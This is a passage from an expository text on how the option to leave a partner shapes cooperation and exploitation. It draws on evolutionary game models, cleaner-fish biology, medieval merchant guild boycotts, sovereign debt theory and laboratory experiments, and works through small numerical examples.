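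In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022), players can sit out a round and then return to the same group. Each cooperator pays 1 into a common fund, which is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among everyone taking part. Anyone who opts out gets a fixed payoff, which is lower than what players get when everyone cooperates but higher than what they get when everyone defects.

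Suppose three people can each contribute 1 unit to a fund that grows by a factor of 1.4 and is split equally. If all three contribute, each ends up 0.4 better off. Someone who holds back while the other two contribute gets about 0.93, which is 0.53 more. If the group responds with one round of general defection and then forgives him, he loses only 0.4, so he still gains by cheating. Now suppose that opting out is worth 0.2, and that everyone also stays out for a round before cooperation resumes. He then loses another 0.2, for a total of 0.6, which is more than he gained by cheating.

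Chen and colleagues simulated populations that could use any fixed rule based on what the group did in the previous round, of which there are 59,049 for three players. Populations in which everyone initially defected reached nearly full cooperation. Under the same conditions, repeated play without the option to stay out produced little cooperation. Three types of rule that respond to cheating with one round of defecting and one of staying out, in either order, made up less than 1% of the available rules but prevailed more than 96% of the time. Removing them reduced cooperation from about 94% to 71.5%, and removing close variants as well reduced it to 40.2%.

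Assortment plays no part in this, since the group never changes. The cheat loses because he has nobody else to cheat while the others stay out, like Ben in the port where no one else would trade with him. Cooperation remained high even when most attempts to opt out failed, and it dropped sharply only when more than nine in ten failed.

A better outside option can undo the effect. If the payoff for staying out were 0.3 instead of 0.2 in the example above, a cheat would lose only 0.5 over the two bad rounds and would gain by cheating. Players may also stop risking cooperation when they can do well enough alone. Chen and colleagues found that a small payoff for opting out was enough to produce high levels of cooperation, but a large one reduced them.

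## What if the stronger side can cheat and the weaker side can only leave?

Hume's knave had to worry that the people he cheated would find out and stop trusting him. Elsewhere in the same *Enquiry*, Hume considers creatures who live among us but are too weak to make us feel their resentment, so nobody needs to fear them. He thought we would owe them kindness but not justice. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial.

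*Hume on Resentment* explains why these creatures fall outside justice. Duties of justice come from conventions among rough equals, whose interests help shape those conventions. The weak creatures neither help make the conventions nor benefit from them, although they are rational enough to obey orders and resent their position.

Hume's creatures obey us and can't withhold anything, and he doesn't suggest that they could leave. Suppose they could, and that we wanted something they would provide only if they stayed. They would be as weak as before, but we might have a reason to treat them well.

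In the port where nobody else would trade with Ben, he did better by being honest with Ana whenever *q* was above one half. That would still be true if he ran the harbour and she could neither cheat him nor hit back. He has reason to be honest because he is worse off without her and can't easily replace her, and neither fact depends on how strong she is.

### Fish that can swim away

Biologists have studied a one-sided relationship of this kind on coral reefs. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, eats parasites off larger "client" fish. According to *Helping in humans and other animals*, it would rather eat the client's mucus, which counts as cheating, and a bite of mucus often makes the client visibly jolt. Most clients can't cheat the cleaner in return. (The "stronger" side here is just the side that can cheat, and it is usually much the smaller fish.)

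Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, modelled encounters in which one side can exploit the other and the victim can leave. As victims gain more power to leave, natural selection can favour milder exploitation, until a relationship that harmed the victim benefits both sides.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a cleaner gets 1 unit of food a second from parasites and *x* units from mucus. In each second the client leaves with probability 0.01 + *kx*², where *k* measures how readily it can break away when bitten. From the whole visit, the cleaner can expect

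(1 + *x*) / (0.01 + *kx*²).

Eating more mucus brings in more food each second but shortens the visit. The total is largest when

*x* = √(1 + 0.01/*k*) − 1.

Suppose the client gains 1 a second from cleaning and loses 1.5 for each unit of mucus the cleaner takes. If the client has little control, with a *k* of 0.00125, the cleaner does best by taking 2 units a second. The client then has a net loss of 2 a second and would be better off without the cleaner. If *k* is 0.008, the cleaner does best by taking only half a unit a second. The client then has a net gain of 0.25 a second, and the average visit lasts 83 seconds instead of 67.

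Johnstone and Bshary also find that exploitation is likely to be milder, and encounters longer, when both sides gain more from cooperating. In the calculation, a cleaner that got 2 units a second from parasites instead of 1 would take about 1.5 units of mucus from the client with little control, rather than 2. Milder exploitation and longer encounters are also likely when cheating brings the exploiter little compared with the harm it does to the victim. They report that observations of cleaners and non-predatory clients match these predictions.

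So far the cleaner has had no other client. Now suppose that a new client arrives, on average, 20 seconds after the last one leaves. The cleaner then does best by maximizing the food it gets per second, including time spent waiting. Even with the client that breaks away readily, that means taking about 1.9 units of mucus a second, so the cleaner is a parasite again. *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (Johnstone, 2008) extends the original model to cover this case. How well the threat to leave works depends on how easily both the victim and the exploiter can find another partner.

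Some client species range widely enough to visit several cleaners, so after a bad experience they can go to another next time. Others have small territories with only one cleaner in reach. They can break off a visit, but they then have to return to the same cleaner or go without cleaning. These clients tend to sanction a cleaner that bites them by chasing it.

Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested both responses in an experiment published in 2005. They fed cleaners from plates of fish flakes and prawn, and the cleaners preferred the prawn. If a cleaner ate prawn, the researchers either chased it with the plate or moved the plate away. Cleaners learned to eat more flakes under both treatments. When the plate was moved away, the cleaner lost only the rest of its meal, so exit alone was enough to make the fish feed against their preference. The researchers responded reliably, though, and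 a hungry client on a reef may put up with a few bites.

### One merchant in a hundred

Merchants who traded abroad in medieval Europe were also the weaker side. In or shortly before 1241, after a Flemish merchant in Boston, England, accused an Englishman of not repaying a loan, English merchants dragged him and five others from their lodgings, beat them and put them in the stocks. They robbed the other Flemings too. A ruler could save himself trouble by not preventing such attacks, or he could take the merchants' goods himself. The merchants' home cities could seldom respond with force, because castles had made attack much harder than defence.

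Rulers knew they could lose by cheating merchants. Edward I complained in 1283 that many merchants were staying away from England because their property wasn't safe there. But losing one merchant hurt a ruler far less than losing trade as a whole. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds emerged because they let rulers commit to protecting foreign merchants. Greif sets out the model in a later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

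In the model, each extra merchant adds to the value of a city's trade until trade reaches its most efficient volume, after which another merchant would add nothing. So at that volume, the last merchant to arrive is worth almost nothing to the ruler.

Suppose that *x* merchants produce trade worth 200*x* − *x*² marks a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 marks when there are 100 merchants. The city taxes trade at 10% and spends half of the tax on protecting merchants, which leaves it 500 marks a year at the peak. To the ruler, a mark next year is worth 0.6 marks today, so losing 1 mark every year, starting next year, is as bad as losing 1.5 marks today.

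If the ruler stops protecting one merchant, he saves 5 marks. The merchant never returns, and the remaining 99 produce trade worth 9,999 marks. The city loses 1 mark of trade and therefore 0.05 marks of net income a year. That lost income is worth less than a tenth of a mark today, so the ruler gains by cheating the merchant. If only 20 merchants came to the port, cheating one would save 9 marks but cost about 12, because each merchant would add much more to the city's trade.

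With these numbers, the fear of losing individual merchants keeps the ruler honest as long as there are no more than 50. If a city relied on this fear, any further merchants would stay away, knowing that the ruler would have no reason to protect them. The city would then have 7,500 marks of trade a year instead of 10,000.

It helps a little if a victim's friends leave with him. In a port of 100 merchants, the ruler would stop cheating individuals if nine merchants left each time he cheated one. But if 10,000 merchants, each a hundredth of the size, handled the same trade, 82 would have to leave for each victim. Greif's chapter proves that any fixed number of friends is too few once merchants are small and numerous enough.

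A boycott by everyone is different because the ruler loses the income from an average merchant for each one who leaves, rather than the income from the last one. If he stopped protecting all 100, he would save 500 marks but lose 500 a year from then on, a loss worth 750 today. The threat of a boycott also deters him from cheating a few merchants, if the boycott is likely enough. Cheating one merchant in ten saves him 50 marks, but a one in ten chance of losing 750 is an expected loss of 75.

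Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish merchants, the Maghribi traders, a 10% tariff rather than the 5% specified by Islamic law. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra tariff. He had provoked the whole group at once, and they had another port to use. A ruler who picked on one merchant at a time would have been harder to stop, especially because news travelled slowly and merchants could disagree about whether he had broken an agreement. A guild could collect complaints, decide whether a boycott was justified and tell everyone when it began.

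### Why a guild has to discipline its own members

Merchants may ignore a boycott even after it is announced. In one version of Greif's model, though, they stay away without any compulsion because they expect the city to cheat anyone who comes. The city has no reason to treat such visitors well, since it expects the boycott to continue whatever it does. This is an equilibrium, but Greif doubts it, because a city desperate for trade would surely try to win some merchants over.

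The city could also make a believable promise not to cheat merchants who trade during a boycott. Once most merchants have left, each of the few who remain is valuable to the city, and the threat that he too will leave is enough to protect him. In the example, the ruler could safely attract 50 merchants during a boycott, and they would still bring him 375 marks a year. A boycott with that many merchants still trading would cost him the equivalent of about 188 marks today, much less than the 500 he could save by cheating everyone.

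| Who stays away | What the ruler saves by cheating them | What their absence costs him |
|---|---|---|
| One merchant out of 20 | 9 | 12 |
| One merchant out of 100 | 5 | 0.08 |
| All 100 merchants | 500 | 750 |
| All 100 at first, but 50 return | 500 | 188 |

So the merchants' own temptation to return can make their threat worthless. Guilds countered this temptation by punishing members who gave in to it. Many guilds had exclusive rights in their home towns, such as control of the retail trade or exemption from tolls, and a member who ignored a boycott could lose his share. Flemish rules of 1240 fined anyone who lodged, ate or shipped goods with an offender five shillings. In 1343 a Genoese merchant who had fallen ill in Central Asia came home through Tabriz, a Persian city that Genoa was boycotting. His father had to justify this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted the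 son because he had been forced to take that route and had carried no merchandise.

As a group, the merchants could therefore only leave the ruler, but they used sanctions against each other to make sure they all left.

In 1280, German merchants and most other foreign merchants in Bruges moved their trade to Aardenburg to protest abuses by Bruges. They returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the other foreigners but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The Italians and Spaniards were well organised, whereas the Kontor, the German office in Bruges, included only the Germans who happened to be there and couldn't punish anyone back home.

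The German towns solved this problem by punishing towns that didn't join a boycott. When they boycotted Norway in 1284, Bremen refused to join, and the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own, and afterwards the city kept its word. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered privileges to merchants from Cologne, but by then a town that broke a boycott faced permanent exclusion from the Hansa, the league of German towns. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

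This sequence fits Greif's account well, but it doesn't prove that discipline was essential. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds needed the power to restrict membership but, with the right strategy, didn't need to enforce boycotts among their own members. Expelling Bremen's merchants both restricted membership and punished disobedience, so it's hard to treat as evidence for only one account.

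Boycotts didn't always deter rulers from cheating, even when merchants observed them. The ruler of Tabriz confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa stopped trading with him. Four years later he promised compensation and good treatment. The traders hurried back and lost goods worth 200,000 lire, and many of them died. A later ruler invited the Italians to return, but after what his predecessor had done he couldn't give them a guarantee they believed, so he lost their trade.

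The theory explains why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise. If guilds had existed only to drive up prices, rulers would have had every reason to keep them out. But merchants could believe the promises of a ruler they were able to boycott, so the ruler attracted more of them. Merchants could also use the same organisation against competitors. Once the Hansa had made its members safe, it set about crushing rival groups of traders.

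### Refusing to lend to a country

A government that borrows abroad is in the ruler's position. Its lenders can't seize the country as they could a house, and courts have less power to enforce its debts than a company's, although *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* notes that sovereign immunity is no longer absolute. Lenders can at least refuse to lend again.

In 1981 the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz modeled how the threat of losing credit could be enough to make a country repay its debts. Countries borrow in bad years and repay in good ones, so a country that can't borrow has to spend less whenever its income falls. Suppose its income alternates between 80 and 120. By borrowing 20 in each bad year and repaying 21 in the next good year, it can spend 100 and 99 instead. If it defaults in a good year, it can spend the full 120, but it will have only 80 in every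 later bad year. It will repay if it is worried enough about those bad years.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that the threat of losing credit isn't enough to support lending to small countries, because a country that defaults can still save. In the example, the country could refuse to pay the 21 it owes in a good year and deposit 20 in a foreign bank at the same interest rate as the loan. It would spend 100 that year and 101 the next, when it withdrew its savings. If it kept doing this, it would have 1 more to spend every year than if it had kept borrowing and repaying. Lenders would foresee the default and refuse to make the first loan.

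Real harvests and export prices aren't so regular, and several bad years in a row could use up the savings. The country would then need something closer to insurance, which it would pay for in advance and which would pay out in bad times. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lending depends on creditors' ability to impose direct sanctions. These go beyond refusing to lend and include, for instance, trying to seize the defaulter's deposits abroad.

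Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, reply that this argument assumes someone can force the foreign bank or insurer to pay. If nobody can, the country may hand over its 20 and never get it back. They therefore study a world where lenders are as free to break their promises as borrowers.

They also drop the idea that lenders will shut out a defaulter forever, because both sides would lose by that and would be tempted to make a new agreement. In their model, the lender stops paying only until the borrower makes a payment that hands the lender the whole gain from starting again, so the break may last only one period. If future access to loans is worth 30 to the borrower, paying 30 to get back in would cost her as much as permanent exclusion, but it would give the lender a reason to agree.

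A defaulter might still try another lender. Suppose a newcomer lends her 20 in a bad year and expects 21 back. When the good year comes, her original lender can offer to take her back for a smaller payment, say 15. She accepts and doesn't repay the newcomer. A newcomer who foresees this won't lend to her. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheat the cheater". It needs no court, but every lender has to know who has lent to whom. They suggest that when neither party can be sued, the main use of a loan contract is to make this information public.

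Which side is right depends mostly on whether a defaulting country has a safe place to put its money. An ordinary bank in a country with working courts seems safe enough, which favours Bulow and Rogoff, but insurance against a collapse in export prices is much harder to find. Kletzer and Wright also note that historically, defaults have generally led to renegotiation rather than a permanent break, and lenders to foreign governments have earned average returns that compare well with those on their own governments' debt. Their model predicts this, although creditors who could have imposed sanctions might have renegotiated too.

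A country that defaults could also lose more than its credit. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, show that reputation can support large debts if a government that cheats its lenders also loses the trust of its other partners. A country can use savings in place of a lender, but not in place of an ally. As in the tribe that expelled Uurguu, the cheat then loses much more than his relationship with the partner he cheated.

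### When do the strong have to care?

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) adapts the economist Albert Hirschman's ideas about leaving and complaining into a short game that can describe cleaners, rulers and debtor governments. In the game, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, put up with it, or complain. If she complains, the government either gives it back or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay.

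The citizen gets *E* if she leaves, and 0 if she stays and accepts the loss. Complaining lowers her payoff by some amount, say 0.2. The government keeps the 1 it took unless it gives it back, and it gets a further *L* if the citizen stays.

The solution starts with her last decision. If *E* is zero or less, she will stay even if the government ignores her. The government then gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by giving in, so it ignores her however much it needs her. If *E* is above zero, she will leave if ignored. The government then gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving in, so it gives in only if *L* is greater than 1, meaning it values her staying more than what it took. The threat of leaving therefore protects the weaker side only if it has somewhere better to go and the stronger side depends on it enough.

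Let *E* be 0.3. If *L* is 2, the citizen complains, gets her property back and ends up with 0.8. If *L* is 0.5, she knows complaining is useless, so she leaves at once and gets 0.3. Leaving protects her from the worst outcome, but the government doesn't mind losing her and will do the same to the next person. The option to leave protects her in both cases, but it can deter the government only when *L* is 2.

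If the government could choose whether to take her property, it would gain nothing by taking it in the first case. It would get *L* whether it took the property and returned it or left her alone, so even a slight inconvenience from her complaint would be a reason not to take it. If *E* were 0.9, she would leave without complaining and the government would get 1 instead of 2, so a government that needed her that much would do better to leave her property alone.

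*L* depends on who is threatening to leave. We can put the merchants' figures in the same form by dividing what the ruler loses when they stay away by what he saves by cheating them. For one merchant in a port of 100, *L* is about 0.015. For all 100 together it is 1.5, and if half of them return it falls to about 0.4. The ruler doesn't depend on any one merchant, but he does depend on them as a group if a guild can stop its members from returning. Clark and colleagues set aside the problem of holding a group together by assuming that citizens who need to act together already do.

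Hume's creatures fail the first condition rather than the second, because they have nowhere to go. Their masters might depend on them completely, as slave owners have depended on slaves, and still have no reason to make concessions.

A government that depends on its citizens also has a motive to stop them leaving. When *L* is 2 and the citizen can leave, the government gets 2. If it can close the border, so that *E* falls below zero, it gets 3. Trapping her with guards, debts or confiscated passports is therefore better for the government than treating her decently, as long as doing so reduces its payoff by less than 1, the value of what it takes from her. Ms Wong said that the diplomat who wanted her work kept her shut in his house. For someone like her, a law that lets her walk out may help more than a right to sue him later.

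## What do people do in experiments when they can leave?

The models so far show when people should leave a partner and how the prospect of being left should change their behaviour. Experimenters put people, usually students, in similar situations and pay them according to what they and their partners choose. People do leave, but often for reasons that aren't in the models, such as resentment of a partner or fear that the partner will leave first.

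Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, expected cooperators to be more likely than defectors to leave a group when both had the option. A cooperator and a defector in the same group get the same benefits from other people's cooperation, but the defector also keeps what the cooperator gives up. In the running example, if half of a player's partners cooperate, a cooperator averages 1.5 a round and a defector averages 3. If players got 2 for leaving, only cooperators would do better by leaving.

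In the experiments, cooperators left no more often than defectors. This may be because people expect others to behave as they do. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, asked participants how many of the others would cooperate with someone who had cooperated first. Participants who would do so themselves expected 48% on average, and those who wouldn't expected 31%. But with these beliefs and the payoffs of the running example, a cooperator would expect to earn about 1.4 a round by staying and a defector about 2.2, so cooperators should still leave first. Perhaps cooperators are willing to earn less by staying, just as they are by cooperating.

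### Calling off the deal

Nosenzo and Tufano wanted to know whether the threat of leaving makes people more generous. They paired students at the University of Nottingham for a single game and gave each 20 tokens. A student got 3 points for each token he kept, and both partners got 2 points for each token he put in a common pot. Two students who kept everything got 60 points each, and two who contributed everything got 80. But whatever his partner did, a student earned one point less for each token he contributed.

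The 68 students who had to play contributed 22% of their tokens on average. Another 68, who could call off the game after seeing what their partner had contributed, contributed 47% on average. Calling off the game gave both partners 61 points. Among the students who could call it off, 25% contributed nothing and 24% contributed everything, compared with 43% and 6% of those who had to play.

Self-interest explains very little of this. Suppose Ana contributes all 20 tokens and Ben contributes 15. Ana gets 70 points and Ben gets 85. If Ana called off the game, she would lose 9 points and Ben would lose 24. If she cared only about her own points, she would accept the 70, and Ben could safely contribute less than she does. Nosenzo and Tufano calculate that two selfish partners would contribute no more than two tokens each.

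But the students who had contributed more than their partner called off the game in 80% of cases, while those who had contributed the same or less did so in only 10%. Like the members of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe who slightly enjoy punishing wrongdoers, the students made a threat believable by being willing to carry it out at their own expense.

When students called off the game, the cheat also lost what he had gained from it. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well leaving deters a hit-and-run player, who keeps what he took.

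The students gained little, if anything, from being able to leave, even though contributions more than doubled. At least one student withdrew in 76% of pairs, which left both partners with 61 points. Even if every remaining pair had contributed everything, the average would have been only about 65.5 points, compared with about 64.4 for the students who had to play.

### When leaving pays both partners the same

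The Nottingham students met only once. Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, studied longer partnerships among 291 people at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, each partner privately chose whether to pay $1 to work on a joint project. Both received $2.50 if the project succeeded or $1 if it failed. The chance of success was 98% if both worked, 50% if only one did, and 10% if neither did.

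On average, two partners who worked got $1.47 each per round, and two who shirked got $1.15 each. If only one shirked, the shirker got $1.75 and the worker got $0.75. Partners saw whether the project succeeded but not whether their partner had worked. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another paid round.

Some participants couldn't leave. For the rest, either partner could end the partnership at any time, and both would then get a fixed amount per round until the game ended. Wilson and Wu tried seven amounts, from $0.75 to $1.35.

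Participants who could leave worked in the first round 62.6% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who couldn't. The difference appeared even when leaving paid so little that hardly anybody did it. Deterrence doesn't easily explain this, because participants could already reduce a shirker's payoff to $1.15 by shirking too, and leaving would reduce both people's payoffs further, to $0.75. Wilson and Wu suggest that having the option to leave prompts people to think ahead.

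How much people earned by leaving had no clear effect on how often they worked during a partnership, but it changed how they responded to a failed project. Experienced participants who had worked on a project that failed then left 4.4% of the time when leaving paid less than $1, and 27.2% of the time when it paid more than $1. In Wilson and Wu's estimates, strategies of shirking permanently after a failure were common when leaving paid little but disappeared when it paid more. People instead gave a partner several chances and then left.

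People began to leave as soon as leaving paid more than $1, the least a shirker can get. Wilson and Wu had predicted that they would start leaving when it paid $1.15, the average payoff if both shirk. A cautious person might reasonably prefer a certain $1.05 to a gamble that usually pays $1, even though the gamble pays more on average.

Paying people slightly more for leaving a partner could make them worse off. Wilson and Wu measured efficiency on a scale from 0%, if both partners always shirked, to 100%, if both always worked. Efficiency averaged about 47% when leaving paid less than $1, but only about 24% when it paid $1.05, which was lower than among participants who couldn't leave at all. It then rose by about 10 percentage points for every extra ten cents, mainly because people whose partnerships had ended received more money.

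The results for the highest amount, $1.35, are the hardest to reconcile with theory. In every equilibrium at least one partner leaves immediately, because the alternative is so good that the threat of losing the partnership doesn't deter cheating. Yet participants worked in the first round 53% of the time. Only 16 people faced this amount, all in one session, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but clearly not all of them did what the theory predicts for selfish players.

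### When one partner gets more

Wilson and Wu also tried three rules that paid the two partners different amounts when a partnership ended. The table compares these rules with one that paid each partner $1.25. It covers the last ten partnerships in each session, when participants had some experience.

| What each partner gets per round after the partnership ends | Worked in the first round | Partnership still going in rounds 2 to 5 |
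|---|---|---|
| $1.25 each | 57% | 70% |
| $1.25 for the one who leaves, $0.75 for the other | 9% | 1% |
| $1.25 for the one who leaves, $1.35 for the other | 48% | 76% |
| $1.25 for the one who worked more, $0.75 for the other | 89% | 94% |

When the person who left got more, 89% of first-round choices were to leave. If both partners left at once, a random draw decided who got the larger amount, so each could expect $1. Each would have got $1.15 if both had stayed and never worked, but whoever stayed risked being left with $0.75. Wilson and Wu compare this to a law firm in trouble, where the first partners to leave can take clients with them and the last ones inherit the debts.

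When participants got a small reward for being left, they wanted the partnership to end but preferred the other person to end it. After working on a project that failed, they shirked 49% of the time and left only 9%. When Wilson and Wu paid both partners the same amount, above $1, participants shirked 25% of the time and left 27%. An employee who gets severance pay if he is fired, but nothing if he resigns, has the same reason to behave badly and wait.

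The last rule produced more cooperation than any other condition in the experiment, and cooperation increased as participants gained experience. It did this by punishing shirking as well as letting partners leave. An imaginary judge, who could see what each partner had done, gave the larger amount to whoever had worked more often, so shirkers lost money. Partners without a judge can't reproduce this just by leaving, and only 27 people tried the rule in the laboratory.

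### Leaving for fear of being left

Partners may race to leave even when an experiment isn't designed to reward leaving first. In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) paired 316 people in Jena, Germany, for 32 rounds, with three partners in turn. In each round, both partners chose between a joint project and one of their own. They then saw each other's choice and decided how much effort to put in, from 0 to 10 units. More effort made success more likely but cost more, and neither partner could see the other's effort.

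The researchers varied how attractive it was to leave by adding free units of effort to a person's individual project. In one version, the individual project paid nothing, and in another, people couldn't leave. Anyone who left could return to the joint project in the next round.

| What happened to someone who left | Rounds with both in the joint project | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
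| Leaving not allowed | 100% | 7.9 |
| Own project paid nothing | 98% | 7.9 |
| Own project, no free effort | 87% | 7.4 |
| Own project, 2 free units | 63% | 7.1 |
| Own project, 4 free units | 30% | 7.2 |

People who worked together averaged about 8 a round in every version, so easy exit didn't lead to better partnerships. People who worked alone earned less, even with 4 free units. Payoffs fell because more people worked alone when leaving was easier. The drop from 7.9 to 7.4 could be due to chance, but the two larger drops probably aren't.

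People who left had judged their partners' effort fairly accurately, but they overestimated the chance that those partners would leave. On average they were wrong about that chance by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the version.

Gaudeul and colleagues give a condition for when someone who thinks only about the current round should stay with a partner. The effort expected from the partner if he stays, multiplied by the chance that he stays, has to be greater than the free effort available alone. Suppose Ana expects Ben to put in 5 units if he stays, and she would get 4 free units by leaving. She should stay if the chance that Ben stays is more than 80%. If the true chance is 90% but she thinks it is 65%, she leaves even though staying would be better for her on average.

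Ben is then alone in the joint project, without the free effort that Ana gets. People in his position averaged about 2.7 to 4 a round. When leaving was easiest, 37% of people whose partner had left also left in the next round. People who had left came back 9% of the time.

Bad luck also caused break-ups. A failed project made people more likely to leave, even after Gaudeul and colleagues controlled for how it changed people's expectations of their partners. The researchers interpret this partly as punishment meant to improve the partner's behaviour. In all but one version of the experiment, though, people whose partners had left and then returned put in no more effort than before.

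A failed project in Jena was also weak evidence that a partner had shirked. Suppose Ana puts in 5 units and thinks Ben is equally likely to have put in 5 or nothing. The project fails 33% of the time if he worked and 52% of the time if he didn't, so after a failure she should think it 62% likely that he shirked. In Pittsburgh, where projects failed only 2% of the time when both partners worked, someone with the same initial belief should think it 96% likely. Yet nearly half of the experienced participants there kept working after such a failure, even when leaving paid more than $1.

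Much of the disagreement between the Pittsburgh and Jena results probably comes from how leaving affects the partner left behind. In Pittsburgh, when leaving paid both partners the same, neither gained by going first. In Jena, each partner had reason to fear the other's departure. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people who start a joint project should limit their own freedom to leave, to reassure their partners. That is sensible advice for two people who are better off together, but the experiment tested only cases where working together paid better on average and nobody could leave a bad partner for a new one.

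### Dropping bad partners and finding better ones

In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) gave people a good deal of information to use when choosing new partners. They ran 94 online games of 12 rounds, each with 24 players. Each player started with five partners and made a single choice to cooperate or defect with all of them. In the original version, a player earned 7 points from a partner for defecting against a cooperator, 4 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

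In most of the games, players could sometimes drop a partner without his consent or propose a new partnership, which the other player had to accept. Everyone could see what everyone else had done in up to five previous rounds.

When partners were fixed, cooperation declined during the game. When players could change at least one partner every three rounds, cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100% until shortly before the end, then fell as low as in the games with fixed partners. Players knew which round would be the last, so a good record was worth little near the end.

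Only 10% of the changes players made ended a partnership. When players could make changes after every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they got from defectors. A cooperator lost 1 point a round by having a defector as a partner and gained 4 by adding another cooperator, so it made sense to use a limited number of changes to find good partners.

Players also didn't have to drop a bad partner to make room for a new one, because they could have as many as 23 partners. Ana, by contrast, has to leave Ben before she can trade with anyone else. But tolerating defectors let them keep the income from their existing partners, and once defection began to spread, cooperators tended to defect as well instead of dropping the defectors.

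Wang and colleagues then made it worse to have a defector as a partner. A cooperator whose partner defected now lost 5 points instead of 1, and two defectors each lost 1 point instead of gaining 1. The share of changes that ended a partnership rose to 22%, and in seven of nine games cooperation was above 90% for at least nine of the twelve rounds. Having no partner earned 0 points, which was now better than having a defector as a partner, so both cooperators and defectors had a reason to drop defectors.

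The players were unusually experienced. Only 108 people played in the 94 games, so each played about 21 times on average. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this in their analysis, but newcomers to a market may be slower to learn whom to avoid.

In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, Efferson, Roca and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can sustain cooperation without any information about their next partners. They recruited 132 participants in Zurich and put them in groups of 31 or 35. Participants occupied some of the cells of a 12-by-12 grid and played 100 rounds with whoever was in the eight cells around them. A player could keep an endowment or contribute it. The experimenters doubled each contribution and divided it equally among the contributor and her neighbours.

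Half of the participants could ask to move to an empty cell before each round. They could see where other people were, but they couldn't recognise anyone or find out how people elsewhere on the grid behaved. They knew only how many neighbours they had just had and how much they had earned. For the other half, the experimenters used the same pattern of occupied cells but assigned people to those cells at random in every round. Neighbourhoods were therefore the same size for both halves, but only the first half could choose when to leave.

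Players who could choose when to leave cooperated about 41% of the time, while the researchers' statistical comparison implies about 23% for those who had no choice. In the last 50 rounds, cooperators who had no choice earned an average of 0.93 times their endowment, and defectors earned 1.21 times theirs. Among players who could choose, cooperators and defectors both earned an average of about 1.37 times their endowment.

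Cooperators moved in 32% of rounds and defectors in 30%, but they moved for different reasons. Cooperators left when few of their neighbours were cooperating, which is much the same rule that Aktipis's Walk Away players follow. Defectors' moves had no clear connection with how cooperative the neighbourhood was. They tended to leave small neighbourhoods, which on average were slightly more cooperative than large ones.

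A successful move also seems to have helped people stay cooperative. Players had to say in advance what they would do if they got the cell they wanted and if they didn't. Those who had cooperated in the previous round and wanted to move chose to cooperate 78% of the time if they succeeded, but only 48% if they had to stay.

This looks like protective exit. As in Izquierdo and colleagues' model, leaving removed the disadvantage of cooperating but didn't make cooperation more profitable than defection. The Zurich result comes from only two groups of each kind, and moving cost nothing, though Efferson and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment by Bednarik and others in which a higher cost of changing partners reduced changes but not cooperation.

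### Can people pick a good stranger?

People in the Zurich experiment learned about their neighbours by playing with them. Gauthier's argument depends on people being able to recognise a cheat before playing with them, and experiments give less support for that.

Nosenzo and Tufano let another 92 students choose between taking 61 points and playing the token game, before the students knew what a partner would contribute. Of these students, 86% chose to play, and they contributed 22% of their tokens, the same share as students who had to play. If cooperators were more optimistic about other people, and so more willing to play, the students who chose to play should have contributed more.

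One possible reason was that 61 points wasn't enough to keep defectors from playing. Nosenzo and Tufano therefore offered another 154 students 70 points to stay out. Only half chose to play, but contributions were again about 22%. Cooperators were more optimistic than defectors but no more likely to take part. Students who said they liked taking risks were more likely to take part.

Some earlier evidence conflicts with this. Nosenzo and Tufano note that Orbell and Dawes found in 1993 that cooperation could increase when people could decline to play a prisoner's dilemma. The two experiments differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

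Seeing a potential partner may not help people much in predicting whether that partner will cooperate. Nosenzo and Tufano cite a study by Belot and others in which people watched clips of a television game show based on the prisoner's dilemma. Viewers rated contestants who went on to cooperate as only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who went on to defect. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people more often rejected partners who intended to cooperate than partners who intended to defect, though the experimenters had expected mistakes in choosing partners to be random.

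These are judgments about strangers, and people may judge neighbours or colleagues more accurately. But nothing in these results suggests that strangers judge each other accurately enough for Gauthier's argument to hold.

### Hiring and firing

Shapiro and Stiglitz argued that workers will shirk unless they fear unemployment. Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr studied a related question in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004). Their participants played firms and workers in a market with more workers than jobs. A firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort. The worker could accept the wage and then do as little as he liked, and the firm could respond only by not hiring him again.

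When firms could recognise workers, they kept those who worked hard and dropped the rest, and effort was high. When the experimenters changed everyone's identification number each round, effort was much lower, because firms no longer knew whom to rehire. The Malawian lender had the same problem with borrowers before it took fingerprints.

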